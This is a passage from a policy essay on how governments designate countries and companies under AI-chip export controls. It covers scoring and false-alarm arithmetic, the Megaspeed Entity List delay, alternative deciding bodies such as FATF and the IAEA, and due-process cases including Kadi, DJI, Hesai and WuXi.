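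This evidence is strong enough to justify a list aimed at diversion, because even the bottom of Epoch's range is 290,000 H100-equivalents. It doesn't support a ranking of countries, because none of the modelled totals is broken down by transit country and a single case can transform a country's record. It is also unclear which country Megaspeed's missing chips should count against, since the company is based in Singapore and its data centres are in Malaysia. The customs gap is evidence about Malaysia in particular. The C4ADS shipments implicate Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia. BIS left Vietnam and India off the five-country list, but the shipments total $13.4 million across all three countries, which is too small to show that BIS was wrong.

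Diversion cases can also come to light years after the shipments. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China in 2023 and 2024, through places including Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch's April tables did not include the case. A diversion rate for 2024 therefore remains provisional for years, and an agency should date its scores and revise them as cases emerge.

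### When most alarms are false

Officials who can't inspect everyone use a screen, such as a set of red flags, to pick out suspicious companies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 data-centre operators divert chips, and the screen flags 80 per cent of those 20 and 10 per cent of the honest operators.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert chips | 16 | 4 | 20 |
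| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged operators, or 14 per cent, are smugglers. There are so many honest operators that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If officials designated every flagged operator, they would restrict about six honest operators for every smuggler.

A hawkish official can still defend doing so. Let p be the probability that a flagged operator is guilty, F the harm from restricting an honest operator, and M the harm from leaving a smuggler alone. Restricting a flagged operator then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone costs pM. Restriction is better whenever

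p > F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the cutoff is 10 per cent, and a 14 per cent chance of guilt is enough. If the two harms are equal, the cutoff is 50 per cent. The disagreement between security officials and companies is often about this ratio, although both sides may talk as if it were about the evidence. An agency could make the disagreement easier to discuss by stating its ratio.

The formula also supports starting with a milder step than designation, such as an inspection. An inspection does an honest company little harm, so a 14 per cent chance of guilt easily justifies one. If inspectors then caught 14 of the 16 smugglers and wrongly accused 5 of the 98 honest operators, 14 of the 19 remaining suspects, or about 74 per cent, would be guilty. This improvement depends on the inspection being independent of the screen, because a company that has fooled the screen with forged paperwork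 will also fool an inspector who reads the same papers.

A flag is also stronger evidence of diversion where diversion is more common. If 200 of the 1,000 operators diverted chips, the same screen would flag 160 of them and 80 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flagged operators would be guilty. Officials may therefore have good reason to take the same flag more seriously in one country than in another. But they need to know how common diversion is in each country, and if they inspect mainly where they expect to find it, they will find most of it there even if it is equally common elsewhere. A few random inspections in every country would give them a fairer baseline.

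Developers of technical screens don't always publish the numbers that officials would need. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but that nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published false-positive rate for detection based on power use. Overall accuracy can't replace that rate, because a screen that never flagged anyone would still classify 98 per cent of the operators in the example above correctly.

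### Whether two teams would produce the same list

If a criterion is clear, two teams who assess the same files separately should name mostly the same countries. Suppose they assess 40 countries. Both teams list the same 6, each also lists 3 that the other leaves off, and neither lists the remaining 28.

They agree on 34 of 40, or 85 per cent. But most countries are easy to leave off, so the teams would often agree even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each team lists 9 of the 40, or 22.5 per cent. By chance, both would list a country 0.225 × 0.225, or about 5 per cent, of the time, and neither would list it 0.775 × 0.775, or about 60 per cent, of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 65 per cent, and

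kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.57 moderate, which is uncomfortably low for a list with serious consequences. The teams disagreed on half of the 12 countries that at least one of them named.

The six disputed countries are the most useful result. If the teams differed because one counted a postponed inspection as a refusal, the drafters can add a definition. But if one team trusted a government's promises and the other didn't, the criterion depends too much on the assessors' temperament. High agreement wouldn't prove that a list is right, because two teams from the same agency may share mistaken assumptions.

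### Missing data, gaming and the place for judgement

Officials will lack data for many countries. Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at the hearing with Peters that BIS had only 11 officers checking end users overseas, and Grunewald and Fist counted one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. So a country may have no refused checks on record because nobody has requested a check there.

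Suppose officials have no diversion rate for P. With equal weights, P scores 3.0 if they enter a 0, 5.5 if they enter a 10, and 4.0 if they average the other three indicators. Their rule for missing data therefore decides whether P is listed. A fair rule would depend on why the figure is missing. If P's government withheld it, officials can reasonably assume the worst, since otherwise governments with bad records would keep them secret. If the United States never collected it, officials should report the range from 3.0 to 5.5 and try to collect the figure.

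People will also try to improve the score without improving the conduct it measures. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes allegations that smugglers used dummy servers to deceive American inspectors, and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia requires in-person inspections for its high-end servers, but it and Supermicro often leave them to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. An indicator such as "share of inspections passed" would therefore reward a country for corrupt inspectors. Serial numbers that independent inspectors read from running machines would be harder to fake.

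Governments can respond to published weights too. If Q passes a law that cuts its score for legal gaps from 7 to 5, its equal-weighted average falls from 4.5 to 4.0 and it no longer qualifies for the list. That is a success if officials enforce the law, but if they don't, Q has avoided listing without changing anything in practice.

The main alternative to a score is structured judgement. Officials answer the same questions in the same order for every country, grade each answer against written descriptions, and then reach an overall view with written reasons. They can take account of facts that no indicator covers, such as a tip that a known smuggler has leased a warehouse near the port, or a new government's dismissal of an honest customs chief. A formula would not reflect either fact until chips had already been smuggled out. But officials can also resolve every doubt in favour of a friendly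 country and still give sensible written reasons.

Officials could sensibly use the score to sort the cases and their judgement to decide the close ones. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, has numerical tests for entry to its review. For chips, officials might normally list countries above 5.5, leave off those below 4.0, and examine the ones in between. With equal weights, R would stay off the list and officials would examine P and Q, which is appropriate because those two scores depend so heavily on the weights. Officials could still override the score for a country above 5.5 or below 4.0 if they recorded why. Over several years, those records would show whether the exceptions had anything in common besides the quality of the evidence.

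## Who should make the designations

Even with a scoring formula, someone must judge the close cases and the exceptions, so it matters which institution does this. A national agency, a legislature, a coalition of supplier countries, a peer-review body or an international organisation could each draw up the list. They differ in expertise, speed, independence and access to intelligence, and in whether the countries and companies they name would accept the result.

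### The committee behind the Entity List

In the United States, the End-User Review Committee decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List. Its members are the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose an addition, and Commerce, which chairs the committee, circulates the proposal. The committee then has 30 days to vote unless all its members agree to wait. It needs a majority to add a name, but a unanimous vote to remove one or change its terms.

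An agency that loses a vote can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President. A case also moves up a level if no majority forms by the deadline. Commerce also chairs both higher bodies, and intelligence officials sit on them without a vote.

The same committee decides which foreign buyers are validated end-users, whom the government trusts to receive certain items without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status but only a majority to revoke it. Both rules make it easier to restrict a company than to relax a restriction.

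Removing a company from the Entity List takes a unanimous vote, so a single doubtful agency can keep it there. Suppose a company no longer belongs on the list, and each of five agencies has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this. If they decide independently, all five will agree to remove it 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the time. A majority would agree about 99 per cent of the time. The real gap is smaller, because the agencies read the same file and tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring unanimity is reasonable only if trusting a smuggler does far more harm than restricting an honest company.

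The committee is well informed. Defense knows who supplies foreign armies, Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, and members can read intelligence that no foreign assessor would see. But the committee is not independent, since every member answers to the President, and Commerce both promotes and restricts American exports.

### Seventeen months over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, stayed off the list for more than two years after Commerce began investigating it in 2024. This happened even though the 30-day vote and the route to the President should stop the committee from leaving a case undecided for long.

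Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments that Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. BIS added the company to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. A supplier can drop a customer immediately, without a vote or a published reason. But it also earns money from its customers, so a government can't leave the decision to the supplier.

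Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he added, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*.

The voting rules make this puzzling. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee. But if the Treasury took part, it, State and Defense had three of the five votes, enough to outvote Commerce. Without the Treasury, State and Defense had two of the four votes and needed Energy's support. A tie would have sent the case up a level.

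Bessent's remark about the pen suggests that Commerce may have delayed the case. It could have done so before a vote, because the 30 days begin only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the procedure sets no deadline for that. It could also have done so after a vote, because BIS drafts the notice that puts a decision into effect, again without a deadline. The committee doesn't publish its votes, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever received a formal proposal.

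IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* relays a report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources. The sources said that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because a listing could raise trade tensions with China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, reportedly told other officials, "That's a decision for the secretary." The published procedure gives the decision to the committee, although under BIS's general rule on the Entity List the committee only "generally" makes it. Axios also reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting, which Commerce denied.

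Commerce may have had good reasons to delay listing Megaspeed. The June 2025 inspection was inconclusive, prosecutors had a criminal case to protect, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. But Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, and it had also held off listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A pause that broad looks more like the result of trade policy than of doubts about the evidence against one company.

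The listing came soon after news of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. BIS named Megaspeed and six other companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS didn't say in the rule that diversion had occurred. The last dated steps in the joint statement are from June 2025, so Commerce could probably have made the same risk finding a year earlier. On the public evidence, the scandal explains the timing better than any discovery about chips does.

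One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed through its Malaysian subsidiary, with that subsidiary's entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. A Commerce official said only that all six were linked to Megaspeed. Lending to a suspected smuggler might justify a listing if the lender knew what the chips were for, but that is a different ground from handling the chips, and the committee could have said which ground it was using.

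The committee also disappointed people who wanted a tougher listing by leaving out "Footnote 4", a label that extends US control to more goods made abroad. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said that without it the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever a foundry makes them. The disagreement mostly concerns less powerful chips. For advanced ones, Megaspeed's Singapore business had faced case-by-case review for four days before the listing replaced it with a presumption of denial.

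Before this dispute, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) proposed barring the chair from overriding the committee's votes on listings. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a copy of the procedure checked in August 2026, contains no such change. The ban wouldn't have helped much if the delay came before any vote. Deadlines for circulating proposals and for publishing decisions would do more.

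### A rule written by other agencies

The White House can also work around a reluctant agency, as it did when the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule for BIS to issue.

The committee decides on Entity List entries, but it can only recommend other changes to the export rules, so the five-country list in that rule didn't need its vote. Naming a shell company in Johor requires a majority of the committee, under a published procedure. Adding Malaysia to the five-country list would affect more people, but it requires only an amendment to a regulation, which agencies normally review among themselves without a published voting rule.

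Moving the drafting out of BIS has advantages. The President is responsible for settling disputes between departments, and a rule that officials had argued over for months came into force. But BIS has to administer wording it didn't write. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS has made drafting errors too, but officials who process applications every day are more likely to notice this one.

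BIS was also short of capacity, according to its critics. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat and an opponent of the administration, cited reports that the agency had stopped issuing licences on time. She also asked about staff cuts, according to the committee's press release. An agency that can't process applications on time will struggle with listings, whoever writes the rules.

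### Naming by statute

A legislature can name a company itself. Congress did so in a 2018 statute that barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed something similar for export controls in November 2026. His MEGA Act would immediately impose licence requirements on Megaspeed, with a presumption of denial, and require Commerce to decide within 30 days whether to list it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). The 30-day limit would supply the starting date that the committee's procedure lacks. The immediate restriction is harder to defend, because Congress would punish the company before asking for a finding.

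The better-known chip bills mostly leave individual companies alone.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China and a few other named adversaries, much as it reviews large arms sales | A House committee approved it in January 2026; its Senate sponsor was still urging Congress to pass it in November |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report diversion | Members introduced it in both chambers in May 2025 |
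| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match US limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Members introduced it in 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend the main export control statute to the remote use of controlled technology | The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November |

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Bessent said in his television interview that the administration already had "all the authorities that we need". That was true for Megaspeed, which the committee later listed under existing rules, but it is less clear for remote access, because BIS itself had asked for the new statute.

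Members of Congress debate and vote in public, and they can act when an agency refuses to. But most members lack the time, expertise and security clearance to judge whether a reseller in Penang is a front. A company named by statute may have to wait for another statute to remove it, even after everyone agrees that naming it was a mistake. The US Constitution also forbids Congress to punish named parties without a trial, so a company could argue in court that a restriction amounts to punishment.

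Congress can avoid much of this by writing the criterion and leaving the names to an agency. It did so in section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, which requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. According to a Pentagon notice of June 2026, he must also add or delete entries at least annually. The End-User Review Committee promises "regular reviews" of the Entity List but doesn't say how often. The 1260H criterion isn't neutral about China, but Congress voted on it openly, and the Pentagon can correct an entry without new legislation.

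### Coalitions of suppliers

If the United States alone refuses to sell, buyers may find another supplier. Countries that make the restricted goods therefore have reason to agree on their controls.

The broadest such group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 countries founded in 1996 and which now has 42 members. Its members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian technology to control, but each decides for itself which exports to license. The founding document says the arrangement isn't directed against any state or group of states, so members don't agree on which countries to refuse. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, existed to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, and each member could veto another's sales there.

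The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition to its lists, including controls aimed at its own military. China, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not members. In 2024 the United States and several partners acted outside the arrangement to adopt matching controls on some advanced chip and quantum technology. That effort produced the licence exception for countries with equivalent controls.

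A smaller coalition can move faster. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment after talks with Washington, though neither named China. Japan required individual licences for exports to all but 42 favoured destinations, and China was not on the list. This approach is convenient for a government that wants to avoid a quarrel, but the criterion for choosing the 42 deserves the same questions as the criterion for a blacklist.

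Pax Silica is a newer US-led group focused on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first months of 2026. Members say they will protect sensitive technology and depend less on unreliable suppliers. The declaration sets no voting rule and no procedure for naming a country of concern.

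Singapore's membership did not keep it off the five-country list. Washington added it less than a year after it signed a declaration about trusted supply chains. The two positions are compatible, because a government can be trusted even if its country is a busy smuggling route. But a coalition with an agreed procedure would at least have shown Singapore the evidence and let it respond before the announcement.

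A coalition of supplier countries knows the technology well and can enforce what it agrees, since its members control what the buyer needs. But its independence is doubtful because its members have commercial interests in who is listed. A member whose companies earn billions from Chinese customers will want a narrow list, while a member whose companies compete with Chinese firms may want a broad one. Countries outside the coalition can easily see it as a cartel.

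### Peer review in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, has the most developed procedure for naming countries. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories.

The procedure starts with a mutual evaluation. Experts from other governments compare the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and grade the country on each, from compliant to non-compliant. They also visit, usually for two weeks or more, to judge 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the police confiscate criminal money. They grade each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. The country can dispute the draft, and FATF or the regional body publishes the report after its members approve it.

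Poor grades lead to a further review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country entered it by meeting any of these tests:

- Assessors graded at least 20 of the 40 recommendations non-compliant or only partially compliant.
- They gave those grades to at least three of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as customer checks and reports of suspicious transactions.
- They graded at least nine of the 11 outcomes low or moderate, with at least two of them low.
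- They graded at least six outcomes low.

A country can also enter if it refuses to take part in evaluations, or if a member nominates it because of a specific threat.

Suppose a country is rated weak on 19 recommendations, two of them core, moderate on eight outcomes and low on one. It meets none of the tests. If the assessors lower one outcome from moderate to low, the country meets the third test and enters the review. Governments argue hardest over the grades because grades require judgment, while the tests are mechanical.

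A country that enters the review normally has a year to fix its main problems before any listing. If it doesn't fix enough of them, FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines and asks the country's senior politicians to commit to it. A country that commits goes on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. FATF reserves its "blacklist" for the most serious cases, such as North Korea, and asks members to take countermeasures against some of the countries on it.

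To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan. Assessors then visit to check that the reforms are working and likely to last, and FATF's members decide whether to remove the country. Pakistan joined the list in 2018 with 27 tasks. In 2021, when it had completed 26 of them, FATF added seven more. FATF removed Pakistan in October 2022 after a visit. A government on the US five-country list has no such plan to follow.

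FATF changed its entry rules in October 2024 because the old ones brought in many poor countries with small financial systems. It now prioritises its own members, high-income countries (except those with very few banks), and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It reviews countries on the UN list of least developed countries only if members agree that they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years instead of one to make progress. A chip list could similarly set a minimum number of chips, so that officials wouldn't spend time on countries with weak customs laws but few chips.

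Politics still affects FATF's listings, because members decide by consensus and a few determined governments can protect a friendly country. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted it by the end of 2024, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. India's foreign minister told party colleagues in 2021 that his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan had already complained that the process was political.

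Even so, the countries that FATF names usually cooperate, partly because banks treat a listing as a warning and partly because the same tests apply to members. Turkey and South Africa were members when FATF put them on its grey list. The United States and China are also members, as are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, four of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026. Their officials are already familiar with this kind of review.

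A similar body for chips would need standards before it could evaluate anyone, and the main obstacle is that its members would disagree about their purpose. Every FATF member can say it opposes money laundering, but China doesn't want to stop chips from reaching China. Peer review could still work among countries that import chips under US rules and want easier access. Assessors from Japan, Brazil, the Emirates and the United States could check inspections, seizures and records without agreeing on whether the controls are wise.

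### International findings and the veto

An agreement that bound both China and the United States would need a body that neither country controlled to make the designations. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons.

IAEA inspectors report suspected non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It then calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions. Sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

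Iran's case shows how long international bodies can take to act. Its undeclared enrichment site at Natanz became public in August 2002. The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the discovery, and most AI chips would be nearly obsolete after a delay that long.

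The Board also has to interpret the word "non-compliance", because the IAEA's statute doesn't define how serious a breach must be. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium without declaring the work. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. It had good reasons to treat South Korea more leniently than Iran, since South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were tiny, while Iran had concealed a large programme for 18 years. But the Board had no written threshold to cite, and South Korea's alliance with the United States made the Board's leniency easy to criticise.

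Even after a finding of non-compliance, a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. In June 2011 the IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. The vote was 17 to six, with Russia and China against, and the Security Council never acted. The problem is worse for AI because the two countries with the most advanced developers are both permanent members. If an American or Chinese laboratory broke an agreed limit on training runs, such as the one proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, its government could veto any Security Council sanctions.

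The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly solved the veto problem. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and none could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

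A compute agreement could reverse the default in the same way. If a new agency's Board found that a member had exceeded the limit, the other members would stop supplying it with chips unless they voted to continue. The United States and China would have to accept this before either knew which of them would break the rules first. Even without sanctions, a finding by inspectors has some value, because governments and companies can act on it themselves.

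### Matching the decider to the list

| Decider | Expertise | Speed | Access to intelligence | Independence | Acceptance by those named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | High | Weeks, unless a department blocks the case | Full | Low | Low abroad |
| Legislature | Mixed | Months or years | A few members only | High from the executive, low from voters and lobbyists | Low abroad |
| Supplier coalition | High on technology | Slow with many members, faster with few | Whatever members share | Low, since members sell the goods | Low outside the coalition |
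| Peer-review body | High on law and enforcement | Years | Little | Moderate | Fairly high where the same tests apply to members |
| International organisation | High if it has inspectors | Years | Whatever members share | High for inspectors, low for voting states | High for findings, lower for sanctions |

No single body does well on every criterion, so the choice depends on the purpose of the list. A smuggler can set up a new company in a few days, so naming companies for diversion suits a national agency, which can act quickly. Peer review is slower, but the delay is worth it for listing countries, which change more slowly than companies and can choose whether to cooperate. An agreement between rivals needs international inspectors. National governments and their allies will keep control of lists of hostile armies, because no country will let a neutral body decide who its enemies are.

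### Separating the findings from the decision

At both the IAEA and FATF, specialists gather and grade the facts, then government representatives decide what to do. A national agency could divide the work the same way and be required to publish any departure from the specialists' findings.

American trade law already has a version of this. When an industry says a surge of imports is seriously harming it, the independent US International Trade Commission investigates and, if it agrees, recommends a remedy. The President can choose a different remedy or none, but has to explain why to Congress.

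For chips, analysts with fixed terms could apply the published criteria and report which ones a company or country met, how strong the evidence was and what remained unknown. They would send the report directly to the End-User Review Committee, so the chair couldn't withhold it. The committee would have 30 days to list the party, decline or postpone. If it departed from the findings, it would publish the reason in general terms, such as a criminal investigation, a pending agreement or harm to an ally.

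The analysts might have reported in autumn 2025 that Megaspeed posed a significant risk of diversion. Lutnick and his colleagues could still have declined to list it because of the trade talks with China, but they would have had to give that reason. For Brazil, a report would have shown whether the analysts found a high diversion rate or the White House added the country for another reason.

Diplomats will object that publishing the reasons for some decisions would undermine those decisions. If the US government announced that it was not listing DeepSeek in order to protect trade talks, Chinese officials would learn that listings were negotiable, and a member of Congress would quickly demand the listing. The government could instead give the reason to a congressional committee in private and publish it a year later. That would weaken the check, but historians and auditors could still find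 a pattern.

Fact and judgement are also harder to separate than the model suggests. "Significant risk", like "unacceptable risk", implies a level of tolerance, so analysts who write it have already made part of the political decision. They could instead report a probability and its range, and let the committee decide whether the risk is significant. But analysts working from a few customs records and an informant may not be able to give a meaningful probability.

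Pressure on the analysts may be the most serious problem. A minister who has to explain every departure from the findings will prefer findings that don't require one, and may pressure analysts before they write anything down. Fixed terms, published dissents and staff from several departments would make that harder but not impossible, because the analysts would still depend on the same government for their next job.

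Some officials would defend discretion more broadly, because export controls are part of foreign policy and voters can remove a president but not an analyst. A president may rightly decide that keeping Malaysia's cooperation in a crisis matters more than punishing a lax customs service. The divided model allows that decision but makes it embarrassing. The embarrassment will sometimes be too great, and a government may then list a country it should have spared because listing was easier to explain. Requiring published reasons for following the findings, as well as for departing from them, would make the two choices more equal, but it would add work for a committee that already struggles to finish its cases.

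## Evidence, notice and the right to challenge

Published reasons come too late if a company first reads them after its suppliers have cut it off. A government can warn a party that it is considering a listing, summarise the reasons, let the party reply, and have someone independent review the decision. Each step can catch a mistake, but each also has a drawback that officials can fairly cite.

### What each protection costs

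Notice before a listing gives a buyer time to stockpile. A reseller that normally buys 200 chips a month could buy 2,400, a year's supply, during a 30-day reply period. Officials can prevent this by starting a short hold on shipments on the day they send the notice. An honest company would then lose a few weeks of deliveries rather than its business. BIS already has a similar tool, the temporary denial order, which it can issue without warning to prevent an imminent violation. The order initially lasts up to 180 days.

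The risk of stockpiling is a weaker argument against giving notice of other kinds of restriction. A customer who rents compute can't store it for later, and a company barred from bidding for government contracts has nothing to stockpile.

A summary of reasons can expose a source. If only three people at a warehouse knew about a shipment on 3 May, telling the company that officials know about it puts all three under suspicion. A right to reply takes up officials' time and lets a dishonest company fit its story to the evidence. Independent review means showing intelligence to more people, and a foreign service that supplied some of it may object.

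### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets without showing him any evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him. The court accepted that a warning would have let him move his money, but held that the EU should have given him the reasons afterwards, so that he could answer them and a judge could review them. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure.

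The EU sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and listed him again. He won again in 2013, when the court ruled that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the person disputes the reasons, the authorities must be able to support at least one of them with evidence. Judges can read secret evidence, but if the authorities withhold it from them, the court decides without it.

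One of the reasons given to Kadi, that he owned Albanian firms that funded extremists, was too vague to answer because it did not name the firms. Most of the others were specific enough, but the EU had only the UN's summary and no evidence to set against his denials. A European government that copied names from the US Entity List would have the same problem if the US did not share its evidence.

The Security Council had created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly because of cases like Kadi's. The Ombudsperson usually spends about four months collecting information from governments, then discusses it with the petitioner and reports to the committee. The test is whether enough information exists today to give a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member opposes it or one of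 them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi through this process in October 2012, nine months before his second court victory.

By 2018 the UN Ombudsperson's process had led to the removal of more than 50 people and more than 25 organisations from the list, and well over half of the completed petitions had succeeded. These results show that an independent reader of the file often reaches a different conclusion from the committee. They don't give the list's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to petition, and someone who has left al-Qaeda can succeed even if the original listing was right. The Ombudsperson's main weakness is that governments can refuse to share their intelligence. The office also covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so people on other UN lists can't use it.

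### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In January 2021 the Pentagon named the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of its list, which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. The Pentagon had to support the listing with "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another might not. It relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi.

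Congress had meanwhile written a broader definition for the current list, under section 1260H. Under one part of the test, as summarised by the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, a company qualifies if it knowingly receives assistance from the Chinese government and contributes to the Chinese defence industrial base. Two companies challenged their listings in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled on both within a week in August 2026.

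In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided on 14 August, an appeals court sent the drone maker DJI's challenge to its Pentagon listing back to the trial judge. According to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, the court accepted that DJI knowingly received Chinese government assistance, because Beijing had given it a status that carries subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan. But the Pentagon had blacked out everything except the heading in the section on how DJI contributes to the defence industry, and the trial judge had upheld its finding on that point without reading the classified version. He must now read it and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it. DJI stayed on the list in the meantime.

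Four days later Hesai, which makes lidar sensors that use lasers to measure distance, won on procedure in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). According to MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025), the trial judge had ruled in 2025 that the lack of a proper procedure had not harmed Hesai, because the company had sent the Pentagon two letters rebutting the main claims. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material it planned to use and let the company respond before the decision became final. It returned the case to the Pentagon without cancelling the listing.

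Although both companies were on the same list, only Hesai won on procedure, probably because the two had to establish their right to a fair procedure in different ways. Hesai showed that the listing damaged its reputation and automatically disqualified it from some government contracts. The court asked DJI to show that the listing broadly prevented it from doing business, which a company with 90 per cent of the world's consumer drone market could hardly do. A company's right to know the case against it should not depend on its sales.

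The Pentagon made the most basic error when it listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-research company. A court ordered the company's removal in November, five months after the listing. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg found that the Pentagon had mistaken the percentage of a fund's money invested in WuXi for the percentage of WuXi that the fund owned. In a hypothetical case, a $10 billion fund invests 5 per cent of its money, or $500 million, in a company worth $50 billion. The fund owns 1 per cent of the company, so an official who reads the 5 per cent as ownership overstates the stake fivefold.

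WuXi could probably have pointed this out in one letter if the Pentagon had shown it the figures first. Winning in court later may achieve little. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a new list with new reasons for including DJI, so the new listing will stand even if DJI wins its case about the old one.

### Two rulings on Anthropic

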